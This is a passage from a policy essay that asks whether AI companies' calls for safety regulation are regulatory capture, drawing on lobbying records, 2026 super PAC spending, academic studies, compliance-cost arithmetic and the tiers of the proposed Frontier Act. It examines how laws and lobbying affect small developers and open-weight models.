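The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 suited OpenAI. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, it omitted the amendment OpenAI disliked, and it included a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for". Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goals.

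None of these requests would have hurt a smaller developer, and a start-up with its own language model would have welcomed most of them. Under the motive claim, a company would instead ask for burdens its rivals can't carry. But the duties OpenAI avoided still had to fall on someone. Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest ones to fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk task, which are often smaller than the company that built it. A start-up selling hiring software would then do the paperwork while its supplier did little. This would give large developers an advantage, but by weakening a rule rather than adding one.

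The white paper's timing weakens the charge of hypocrisy. It came two months before ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, so OpenAI could have changed its mind in between. But in May 2023, the month he asked senators for a licensing agency, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. His two positions are consistent if he wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for the models he was selling, which is roughly what he had told Senator Hirono. That position was also convenient for OpenAI. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum.

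### Lobbying disclosures and campaign money

American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, so OpenAI was a small lobbyist by comparison in the year of SB 1047. The forms list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but usually not which side they took. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that OpenAI and a16z both lobbied against state safety rules.

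Campaign money is more informative, because the donors chose groups with declared aims. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited donations as long as they spend independently of the candidates they support. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the November 2026 congressional elections.

Leading the Future, a political network that wants a single national framework for AI, started in August 2025. Federal filings show that it received $125 million from a16z, the firm's two founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). Early reports had described the same figure as commitments. Other contributors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, according to Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries*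 (2026). The network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, opposes state rules and urged Congress to adopt a March 2026 White House plan that would preempt them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

**Public First** started a few months later to oppose it. Its non-profit, Public First Action, isn't required to name its donors. It passes money to a Democratic super PAC, a Republican one and a bipartisan one. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the group's priorities, which include more transparency from AI companies, export controls on chips, and no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard.

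| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, a16z, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic ($40 million to the non-profit), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Money raised | $125 million | More than $80 million by 30 June, before Anthropic's second gift |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
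| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's fundraising total comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

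Anthropic (2026), announcing its second gift of $20 million to Public First Action in July, wrote that both donations were for public education and policy work and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate. Birnbaum's headline and opening describe the first gift as support for candidates. Even if the group kept the accounts separate, the restriction matters less than it seems, since every dollar Anthropic gave for education freed a dollar from another donor for campaigning. By the end of June the group had at least $60 million from donors other than Anthropic, and outsiders know little about who most of them are.

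Anthropic's restriction didn't cover its employees' personal money. In July, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Amodei's gift, and Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reported that several Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in a single quarter.

The July announcement pointed policymakers to the framework that Anthropic had published in June, and repeated the company's requests for tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. In 2024 Anthropic's requests had mostly weakened SB 1047. Two years later it was paying for a campaign to give the government a veto over frontier models. Judged by spending alone, the motive claim fits Anthropic better in 2026 than at any time before. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) relays a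 Wall Street Journal report that critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to use regulation to hinder competition, while Amodei and the company say their concern about safety is authentic. A veto over models above a high threshold would affect Anthropic first, and the gift doesn't show whether the company expects to cope with it better than its rivals.

The same theory fits OpenAI badly. In 2023 Altman was the obvious example of Andreessen's bootleggers. Three years later Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main backers of the same super PAC, Leading the Future, whose purpose was to stop the sort of law a cartel would need. Fox News notes that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, so their gifts don't prove what OpenAI wanted as a company. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told employees he had no plans to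 give the group another $25 million, calling the matter a distraction. On 21 October Reuters reported that he was urging AI safeguards while the group he had funded opposed regulation, and at the end of November he and Altman published their proposal to limit superintelligence.

In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign-finance laws, counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. It treats the donors as one industry buying favourable treatment. The total is useful for judging the influence of rich donors in general, but it combines Anthropic's money with money raised to defeat Anthropic's policies, so it does not prove that "Big AI" bought safety rules or bought their absence.

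The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on his race. NDTV Profit's later figures for the race add up to about $23 million. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival, but Bores still lost. It did better with Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote a state AI law. Both won seats in the House.

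These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules. Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, which raised its success rate, and Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Many of the advertisements didn't mention AI. Koltai describes one, paid for with Leading the Future's money, that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a warrior for it. Public First's committees ran similar advertisements in Texas. Politicians will notice who paid for the advertisements, as the networks intend, but few viewers could have known that they were about preemption.

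### What researchers have found about industry influence

Most academic work on capture in AI policy describes companies trying to get less regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts mostly worried about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten described academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding and access.

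Interviews with 17 people can't measure how much influence companies have. They show what informed observers believe, and observers who already distrust the industry may be more willing to talk about capture. The answers about agenda-setting do give critics some support. A company that persuades Congress to spend a year on extinction risk has influenced the agenda, whether or not Congress goes on to require licences. It may also have diverted attention from discrimination, copyright or jobs, a complaint that usually comes from the left and has little to do with barriers to entry.

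Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make a related argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), a legal and conceptual analysis with no survey or experiment. They argue that companies can use protective techniques they develop themselves, such as safety evaluations and content moderation, to steer officials toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company can cite its own tests, for example, when a legislator proposes compulsory ones. OpenAI used its precautions this way in a 2022 white paper, describing them at length and suggesting they were reason enough not to call its systems high-risk. Yew and Judge include open-source releases among the practices that can serve this purpose, so their argument applies to Meta as well as OpenAI. The usual accusation is that companies use safety talk to bring about rules that favor them, whereas Yew and Judge argue that companies can use it to avoid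 rules.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is closer to Ng and Andreessen. His *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that safety rules for a new technology are vulnerable to capture by organisations with an economic stake in them. He reasons from how regulation tends to work, not from what AI companies did, so his argument is a reason to design rules carefully but can't show whether a particular bill was captured.

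The largest body of data comes from Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They tested the theory of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the money to produce or check. Federal agencies usually have to invite written comments from the public when they consider a rule, and the researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related notices from ten agencies. They discarded attachments under two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers sorted them by type and by who had cited them.

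After controlling for comment length, companies supplied less evidence than other groups, though they should have supplied the most if information capture worked through comments. Universities, governments and civil-society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. All kinds of commenters cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

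The study counts what people cited and can't show which comments changed an agency's decision. Tran and colleagues review earlier research with mixed results. Some of it found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited led to no change in the binding text. Many of the 40 notices were also requests for information, which come before anyone has written a rule. Companies with good lobbyists may also not need to cite research in public comments. The Commission's record of OpenAI's 2022 meeting in Brussels is available because Time asked for it, and a collection of public comments wouldn't include such a record.

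In Carpenter and Moss's terms, most of this research concerns corrosive capture. It therefore supports distrust of AI companies but undermines the particular reason that Ng, LeCun and Sacks gave for it. A company could weaken a law that already binds it and also ask for a licensing requirement that would later bind its competitors. But the second needs its own evidence, and there is little beyond Microsoft's blueprint, Altman's testimony and the proposals of 2026.

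### Warnings from people with nothing to protect

The claim about motive is also hard to reconcile with the dates of the warnings. Two came from people with no product to protect: Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In February 2015, months before he and others founded OpenAI, Altman wrote the warning about superhuman machine intelligence that Blumenthal read out at the 2023 hearing, so he could hardly have been protecting the company's market share.

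Altman's early warning shows that he didn't invent the belief for the lobbying campaign, but he could still have exploited it later, and his record allows that reading. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction and named the labour market as the main thing to worry about. Someone who warns of catastrophe while raising money and recruiting, then stops when investors and regulators are watching, might be using fear as advertising. That would be cynical, but it differs from wanting a barrier to entry, which would have required him to keep the fear going while legislators were writing laws.

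Most heads of the largest technology companies never warned that AI could cause extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos thought them overhyped. If talk of extinction were good for big companies in general, more of them would have tried it. Microsoft is a more awkward case for the industry. In May 2023 it proposed licences for powerful models and the data centres that run them. A month later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Microsoft could have been thinking about cyberattacks, which don't require a superhuman machine. But a company that wants licences without sharing Altman's and Amodei's fears looks more like Yandle's bootlegger than they do.

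The regulatory-capture argument is harder to apply to the academics. Bengio and Hinton campaigned for SB 1047 without working for any company it covered, and Hinton had resigned from Google. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, a smaller developer, but that would if anything give him a reason to oppose barriers to entry. Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, in 2025 with money from donors who care about AI safety, including Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. This gives him a stake in people taking the danger seriously, but he gains nothing if a smaller developer has to close.

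### Who pays the safety groups

Critics have a better case about the money behind the campaign for safety rules, much of which comes from a few donors. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has been one of the largest funders of research on catastrophic AI risk. Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports many of the same organisations. Both men invested in Anthropic's first major funding round. Neither started worrying about AI because of that investment. Tallinn had helped found a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012, nine years earlier. In 2017, Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

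Some of the money has gone to people inside government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics thought the fellows would push Congress to focus on long-term dangers and licensing. This is a plausible channel of influence and probably a cheaper one than advertising. Fellows can have an effect without following a donor's orders if the programme mostly attracts people who already share the donor's concerns. The groupthink that the House of Lords committee described in 2024 works in the same way.

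Congress has few staff members who understand AI, though, and without fellows funded by philanthropists it may rely on fellows funded by technology companies. The Politico report that the Lords cited named Google and Microsoft among the companies funding such fellows. Cruz complained in 2024 about former employees of big technology companies writing the rules. A law that made Congress pay for its own experts would have dealt with both the philanthropists' fellows and the companies' fellows.

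Whether philanthropic money supports the motive claim depends on what the donors would gain. Moskovitz and Tallinn would profit if rules protected Anthropic from competition, but they would lose if the groups they fund persuaded Congress to halt frontier development, which some of Tallinn's grantees would like. Encode AI's public attack on Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026 suggests that Tallinn's funding doesn't make groups side with the company he invested in. The funding does affect which concerns have full-time advocates. Small developers who object to a bill have no comparable foundation, although a16z has supported them.

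### What the critics stand to gain

Andreessen Horowitz, which manages more than $100 billion, is the best-financed critic, and its interests go beyond defending start-ups against incumbents. Latin Times' *Who Is Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley Powerhouse Outspending Musk and Soros* (2026) cites a New York Times count that the firm and its founders had given more than $115 million to federal politics in this election cycle, part of it to promote cryptocurrency. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) lists the coding company Cursor and the ranking site LM Arena among its AI holdings. Both would suffer if rules made models scarcer or more expensive. The firm also led an investment round in Mistral in December 2023, the month EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act.

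Fox News describes a16z as a major investor in OpenAI too, so the firm would share in the profits of the cartel it accused OpenAI and other companies of seeking. This makes its opposition to licensing slightly more credible. But many more of its investments gain from having no rules at all, even on fraud, privacy or children, and its super PAC supports preemption, which would benefit both OpenAI and Cursor.

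Meta had a simpler interest when LeCun worked there. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue, while free models drew developers to its technology and away from its competitors'. A ban on publishing weights would have ended that strategy. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of AI, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook might do the world harm. LeCun was there. As with Altman's 2015 warning, the position came before the product it later protected, and a large company was worrying about regulation long before anyone proposed a licence. The Los Angeles Times reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through two super PACs of its own, more than Public First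 says it spent on the midterms.

Andrew Ng has conflicting interests. He runs AI Fund, which starts and backs AI companies, and sells courses to people who want to build things with AI, so a rule that made models harder to obtain would hurt him. He also joined Amazon's board in 2024. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models to cloud customers, so Ng has a duty to the shareholders of a company that gains when Anthropic does. His warnings about Anthropic's allies are not what one would expect from someone with that duty. His main argument, that governments should regulate applications, has been the same since before he joined the board.

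Nvidia makes money from almost everyone in the dispute. It sells chips to OpenAI, Google, Meta and the start-ups, and has agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A market with fifty developers probably suits it better than one with three, since three large customers can bargain for lower prices or design their own chips, as Google has. A joint slowdown would be even worse for it. In June 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this. Huang had earlier compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. His sharpest conflict with Anthropic is over export controls, which stop Nvidia selling its best chips in China. Anthropic has urged Washington to tighten them. Huang therefore has a direct financial reason to call Amodei's safety arguments self-interested, though Amodei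 also has a competitive reason to want the controls. The Los Angeles Times noted in February 2026 that Nvidia had no political action committee of its own.

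## What safety rules cost entrants and open-weight developers

Huang, Ng and Andreessen would all lose money if strict rules made models scarcer, but they could still be right about what such rules do to small competitors. Anyone can check that claim without judging their sincerity, but few people have published what the rules actually cost.

### One bill, three companies

Suppose a law requires every developer of a frontier model to keep a safety team of eight people, at $300,000 each a year, and to hire an outside auditor for $1.5 million a year. Lawyers and computing for tests cost another $1.1 million, bringing the total to $5 million a year. All these figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the burden falls.

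| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, firms up to $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 0% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm would spend 5,000 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the largest. The largest firm would pay more because it has more models to test, but even ten times the cost would be only 0.1 percent of its revenue. The exemption spares the two smaller firms this cost. A company whose revenue grows from $500 million to $501 million would then have to spend $5 million, which is a nuisance but gives it little reason to stop growing.

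The first row is also a bit artificial, because a company with $10 million in revenue can't train a frontier model without investors' money. A training run of 10^26 operations costs something like $100 million, and the compliance bill is 5 percent of that. Measuring the bill against revenue therefore exaggerates the burden on a well-funded newcomer, though not on a volunteer project or a small company that adapts somebody else's model.

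If compliance costs $5 million and the largest firm already spends $4 million of that voluntarily, the law adds only $1 million to its costs. A newcomer with none of the required measures in place would have to pay the full $5 million, which would widen the gap between them.

### Who has estimated the real costs

The Commerce Department produced the closest thing to an official cost estimate for a frontier rule in 2024, when it proposed a permanent version of Biden's reporting requirement. It estimated that the survey would take companies about 5,000 hours a year in total, and that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. At $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. The department had a reason to guess low because the rule was its own, and the rule required reports but not audits. Even so, the estimate would have to be 100 times too low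 before the cost mattered much next to a $100 million training run.

European estimates are higher, but they cover the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. In 2021 the European Commission published a study of these duties that it had commissioned from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The study estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation lists technology companies among its funders, used the study to warn that a firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit. CEPS replied that this assumed the firm had no quality-management system to begin with. Neither estimate covered duties for frontier developers, which the Act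 did not yet contain.

The largest figure in the American debate is an estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it comes from the chief economist of CCIA, the trade association that published the business letter against SB 1047. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that he expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers every kind of state AI law, 131 of which passed in 2025, so it is almost no help in working out what SB 53 costs a developer.

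Start-ups dispute that exemptions spare them the cost of safety rules. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, reports their objection in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) but gives no figures. Their objection is plausible. A bank that buys software from an exempt start-up may still demand the safety documents that a large supplier has to produce, and a company that expects to cross the threshold next year has to start hiring for compliance now. The table above doesn't include either cost.

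### The evidence from Europe's privacy law

Vance used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as his evidence in Paris, and economists have studied it far more closely than any AI rule. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites cut their use of these vendors by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the big vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Both changes faded by the end of the year, except among the advertising vendors that regulators were watching most closely.

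Other studies found larger and more lasting harm to small firms. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half. Their result depends heavily on timing, and changes to the store's own rules could explain some of the decline. In a 2022 working paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies across 61 countries and found that exposure to the GDPR reduced profits by about 8 percent on average. The reduction was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while the largest were relatively unaffected.

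This is good evidence that a broad rule with fixed costs can favour incumbents. It is weaker evidence about frontier rules because their main duties bind only a handful of companies, which is also why Vance's comparison was loose. There aren't thousands of small frontier developers for SB 53 to drive out, and if five rich companies each spend $5 million more, their market shares will stay the same.

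One part of the comparison does apply to AI. The small vendors lost business in 2018 because websites dropped them. Websites were legally responsible for what their vendors did with visitors' data, and they trusted Google to keep them out of legal trouble. Exempting the small vendors would not have helped much, since their customers were making the decision. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that exempting small AI developers would make buyers trust those developers less. If insurers or large customers come to treat an audited model as the safe choice, small developers could lose sales even if they have no legal duties.

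Medical device rules are a closer match for AI licensing than privacy rules are, because only a few companies make each type of high-risk device and American law requires approval before sale. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited 34 percent longer, or about seven months, than the companies that followed it. She estimated that the delay added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing the device to market. She also found that small firms were less likely to go first.

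If the same pattern held for AI, the pioneers would mostly be Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They would wait longer while a testing agency learned its job, and the agency would then clear followers faster. A small company with an unusual design would be a pioneer too, with less money to live on while it waited. Stern also found that waiting times fell once the regulator published objective guidelines, which is a point against the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models.

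### Duties that end when the weights are public

Some duties are no easier for large developers to meet, because no amount of money lets a developer control copies of a model that strangers have downloaded. Meta can no more do this than a volunteer can. An exemption for small firms therefore doesn't help the largest publishers of open weights, whose models many start-ups build on.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it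 in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours strong safety rules, points out in *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) that open-weight models "cannot have a kill switch" and that the bill exempts them in several ways, partly because it covers only systems that a company hosts. He expects defenders of open models to oppose the bill anyway, because developers would have no way to comply if Congress later dropped the exemption. The worry is reasonable, since laws do change, but Mowshowitz answers that a government that wanted to ban open models already has other tools to do so.

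The exemption has a drawback too, because a shutdown law that covers only the models easiest to shut down leaves out the ones nobody can recall. The exemption also gives a small advantage to developers who publish their weights, the reverse of what LeCun feared.

A developer that publishes its model's weights can still meet duties that end at release. It can test the model with the safeguards removed, since users will remove them, and publish the results. It can also sell access for a few months before publishing the weights, and see what people do with the model while it can still close their accounts. These precautions take time and lose the developer some revenue, and they can't fix a danger discovered a year after release.

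If the effect claim is right, open developers facing such laws will delay releases or stop publishing. There is little sign of that yet. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July, after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. But Moonshot is in Beijing and has less to fear from Californian officials than an American company does. American open models had fallen behind by then, and according to a post quoted by thezvi, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was meeting laboratories to discuss how to catch up. SB 53 is unlikely to have caused them to fall behind, since it leaves developers free to publish.

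### How a threshold ages

A compute threshold that exempts small developers today may cover them in ten years. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million now and the price halves every two years, the same run would cost $25 million after four years and about $3 million after ten. A company with $10 million in revenue could then afford the run, and the $5 million annual compliance bill from the earlier example would be larger than the cost of training.

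Better algorithms make the threshold outdated in the opposite direction, by reducing the computing needed for a given ability. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the computing an image classifier needed to reach a fixed standard fell 44-fold over seven years. If language models improved at that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.3 × 10^24 in seven years, which is below even the European threshold. The law would then cover companies that train large, unremarkable models and miss small models with the abilities that worried legislators.

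Raising the threshold spares more entrants but misses more dangerous small models, and lowering it does the reverse. Legislators can protect entrants by adding a test of revenue or spending, as SB 53 did, but such a test does not help with dangerous small models.

### What the Frontier Act would do

The most detailed federal attempt to deal with these problems is the Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each of which takes on the duties of the tiers below it. Its financial thresholds use three-year totals for a company and its affiliates combined.

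| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register and pay a fee; hire an independent auditor every year |
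| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

The only test for coverage in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was revenue above $500 million a year. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The July version lowers the revenue threshold to about $17 million a year on average, but it covers only companies that have also spent $1 billion. A supporter quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office said that tying coverage to research spending lets smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

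The arithmetic mostly supports this. A $5 million compliance bill would take 30 percent of the revenue of a company that only just qualifies as large, but only 1.5 percent of the roughly $333 million it would spend on AI each year. Its investors would probably care more about the delay from an audit than about the fee. A laboratory that spends billions and sells almost nothing would remain in the lowest tier, which helps newcomers but is odd for a safety law.

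The lowest tier costs little to comply with. Its reports cover matters such as a model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, plus the results of risk assessments made under a safety framework, which only larger developers must have. The penalties can take a larger share of a small firm's revenue, because any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules can owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The maximum fine for one violation on one day is 10 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 million, and 0.002 percent for one that earns $50 billion. SB 1047 had scaled its penalties to the cost of training the model.

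One sentence in the Frontier Act could cover far more companies than the sponsors seem to have intended. The count of operations includes the original training run and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A start-up that adapts a published model trained with more than 10^26 operations might therefore become a frontier developer itself, with its own reports to publish, though the phrase may refer only to a developer's own earlier model. SB 1047 had settled the question by setting a minimum of $10 million in fine-tuning costs, but the Frontier Act has no such minimum.

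### Whether it restricts open models

The dispute over open models started before most people had read the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the first analysis he saw came from someone who had asked Claude Fable about it and concluded that the bill didn't kill open source but was awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz, who hadn't read the whole bill either, replied that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model regardless of what the government decides.

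The text addresses the complaint about thresholds by allowing Commerce officials to raise the compute, revenue and spending figures after a review every two years, but not to lower them. An incumbent that wanted to use the agency against its rivals could lobby only to keep the thresholds where they were. If computing became cheaper, this might bring more firms into the lowest tier, but not into the tiers with the expensive duties.

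The bill contains no separate rule for open-weight models, and its ordinary duties are ones that a publisher can mostly meet.

| Duty or power | Who it reaches | Can a developer comply once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the model | Every frontier developer; publishing weights may itself require a new report | Yes |
| Protect the weights from theft | Large developers, for weights that are not public | Yes, because the duty ends at publication |
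| Report incidents | Every frontier developer, once it learns of one | Partly, since it has no logs of what users do |
| Monitor or shut down users' copies | Nobody | No such duty |
| Stop deployment under an emergency order | Any frontier developer, whatever its size | It can stop its own distribution, but existing copies remain |

The emergency order is the main restriction. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of 90 days. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Hugging Face would probably have to take down the files once it had notice of the order. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already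 downloaded the files would not violate the order by running them.

A developer could comply with an order, but this wouldn't achieve much. An official who understood that would want to act before publication, and could, because the power covers development as well as deployment. A small company with one product would suffer most, because 45 days without it might put the company out of business, and the courts could review the first order only on constitutional grounds. In return, the bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Officials could no longer improvise restrictions for that reason, as they may have done with export controls on Claude Fable 5.

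Licensed verifiers could also put pressure on open models, but only those from the very largest developers, probably including Meta. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, so a cautious verifier would be stricter with open-weight models. The bill's standard leaves some room to approve them, because the verifier must weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and wide access is a benefit.

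Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* makes the best case that the bill would still protect incumbents. It accepts that a "garage lab" would not face a licensing board, but argues that if only three firms qualify as verifiers and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. The same newsletter cites a Washington Examiner report from September that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the bill.

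The shortage of verifiers is a real risk, given how few organisations can do METR's work. But the bill doesn't make a developer wait for a verifier's approval before it releases a model, and only very large developers need a verifier. The most exposed company would be one that has just passed $5 billion in revenue and has 90 days to find an available verifier, which is an unusual position for an entrant. OpenAI would be in the tier with the heaviest duties, so its support doesn't fit well with the idea that the bill is a barrier against small rivals. It more likely supports the bill for its limits on state laws, which companies had wanted for years. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of those limits.

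Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, expects them to compete and improve their methods. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on barriers to entry for verifiers, so its sponsors were at least aware of the problem.

The bill may change considerably before a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would leave stricter state laws in force and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build its successors. Covered companies would then bear the cost of complying with both the federal rules and any stricter state ones, while start-ups below the thresholds would bear almost none of it.

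### Ways to shift the burden

Exemptions based on revenue or spending are the simplest remedy for fixed compliance costs, and the 2025 laws and the Frontier Act all use them in some form. But a small company can build something dangerous, and the Hugging Face breach showed that a model can do harm without being on sale. Increasing duties gradually would remove the sudden jump in obligations at the threshold.

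Ng's proposal to the Senate, stricter rules for companies with more users, has no threshold at which costs suddenly jump. If compliance cost five cents per user each year, a service with 100 million users would pay $5 million and a research project with 100 users would pay $5. Besides fitting weapons risks poorly, the design is hard to apply to open-weight models because the publisher doesn't know how many people use its model. Download counts are a bad guide, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

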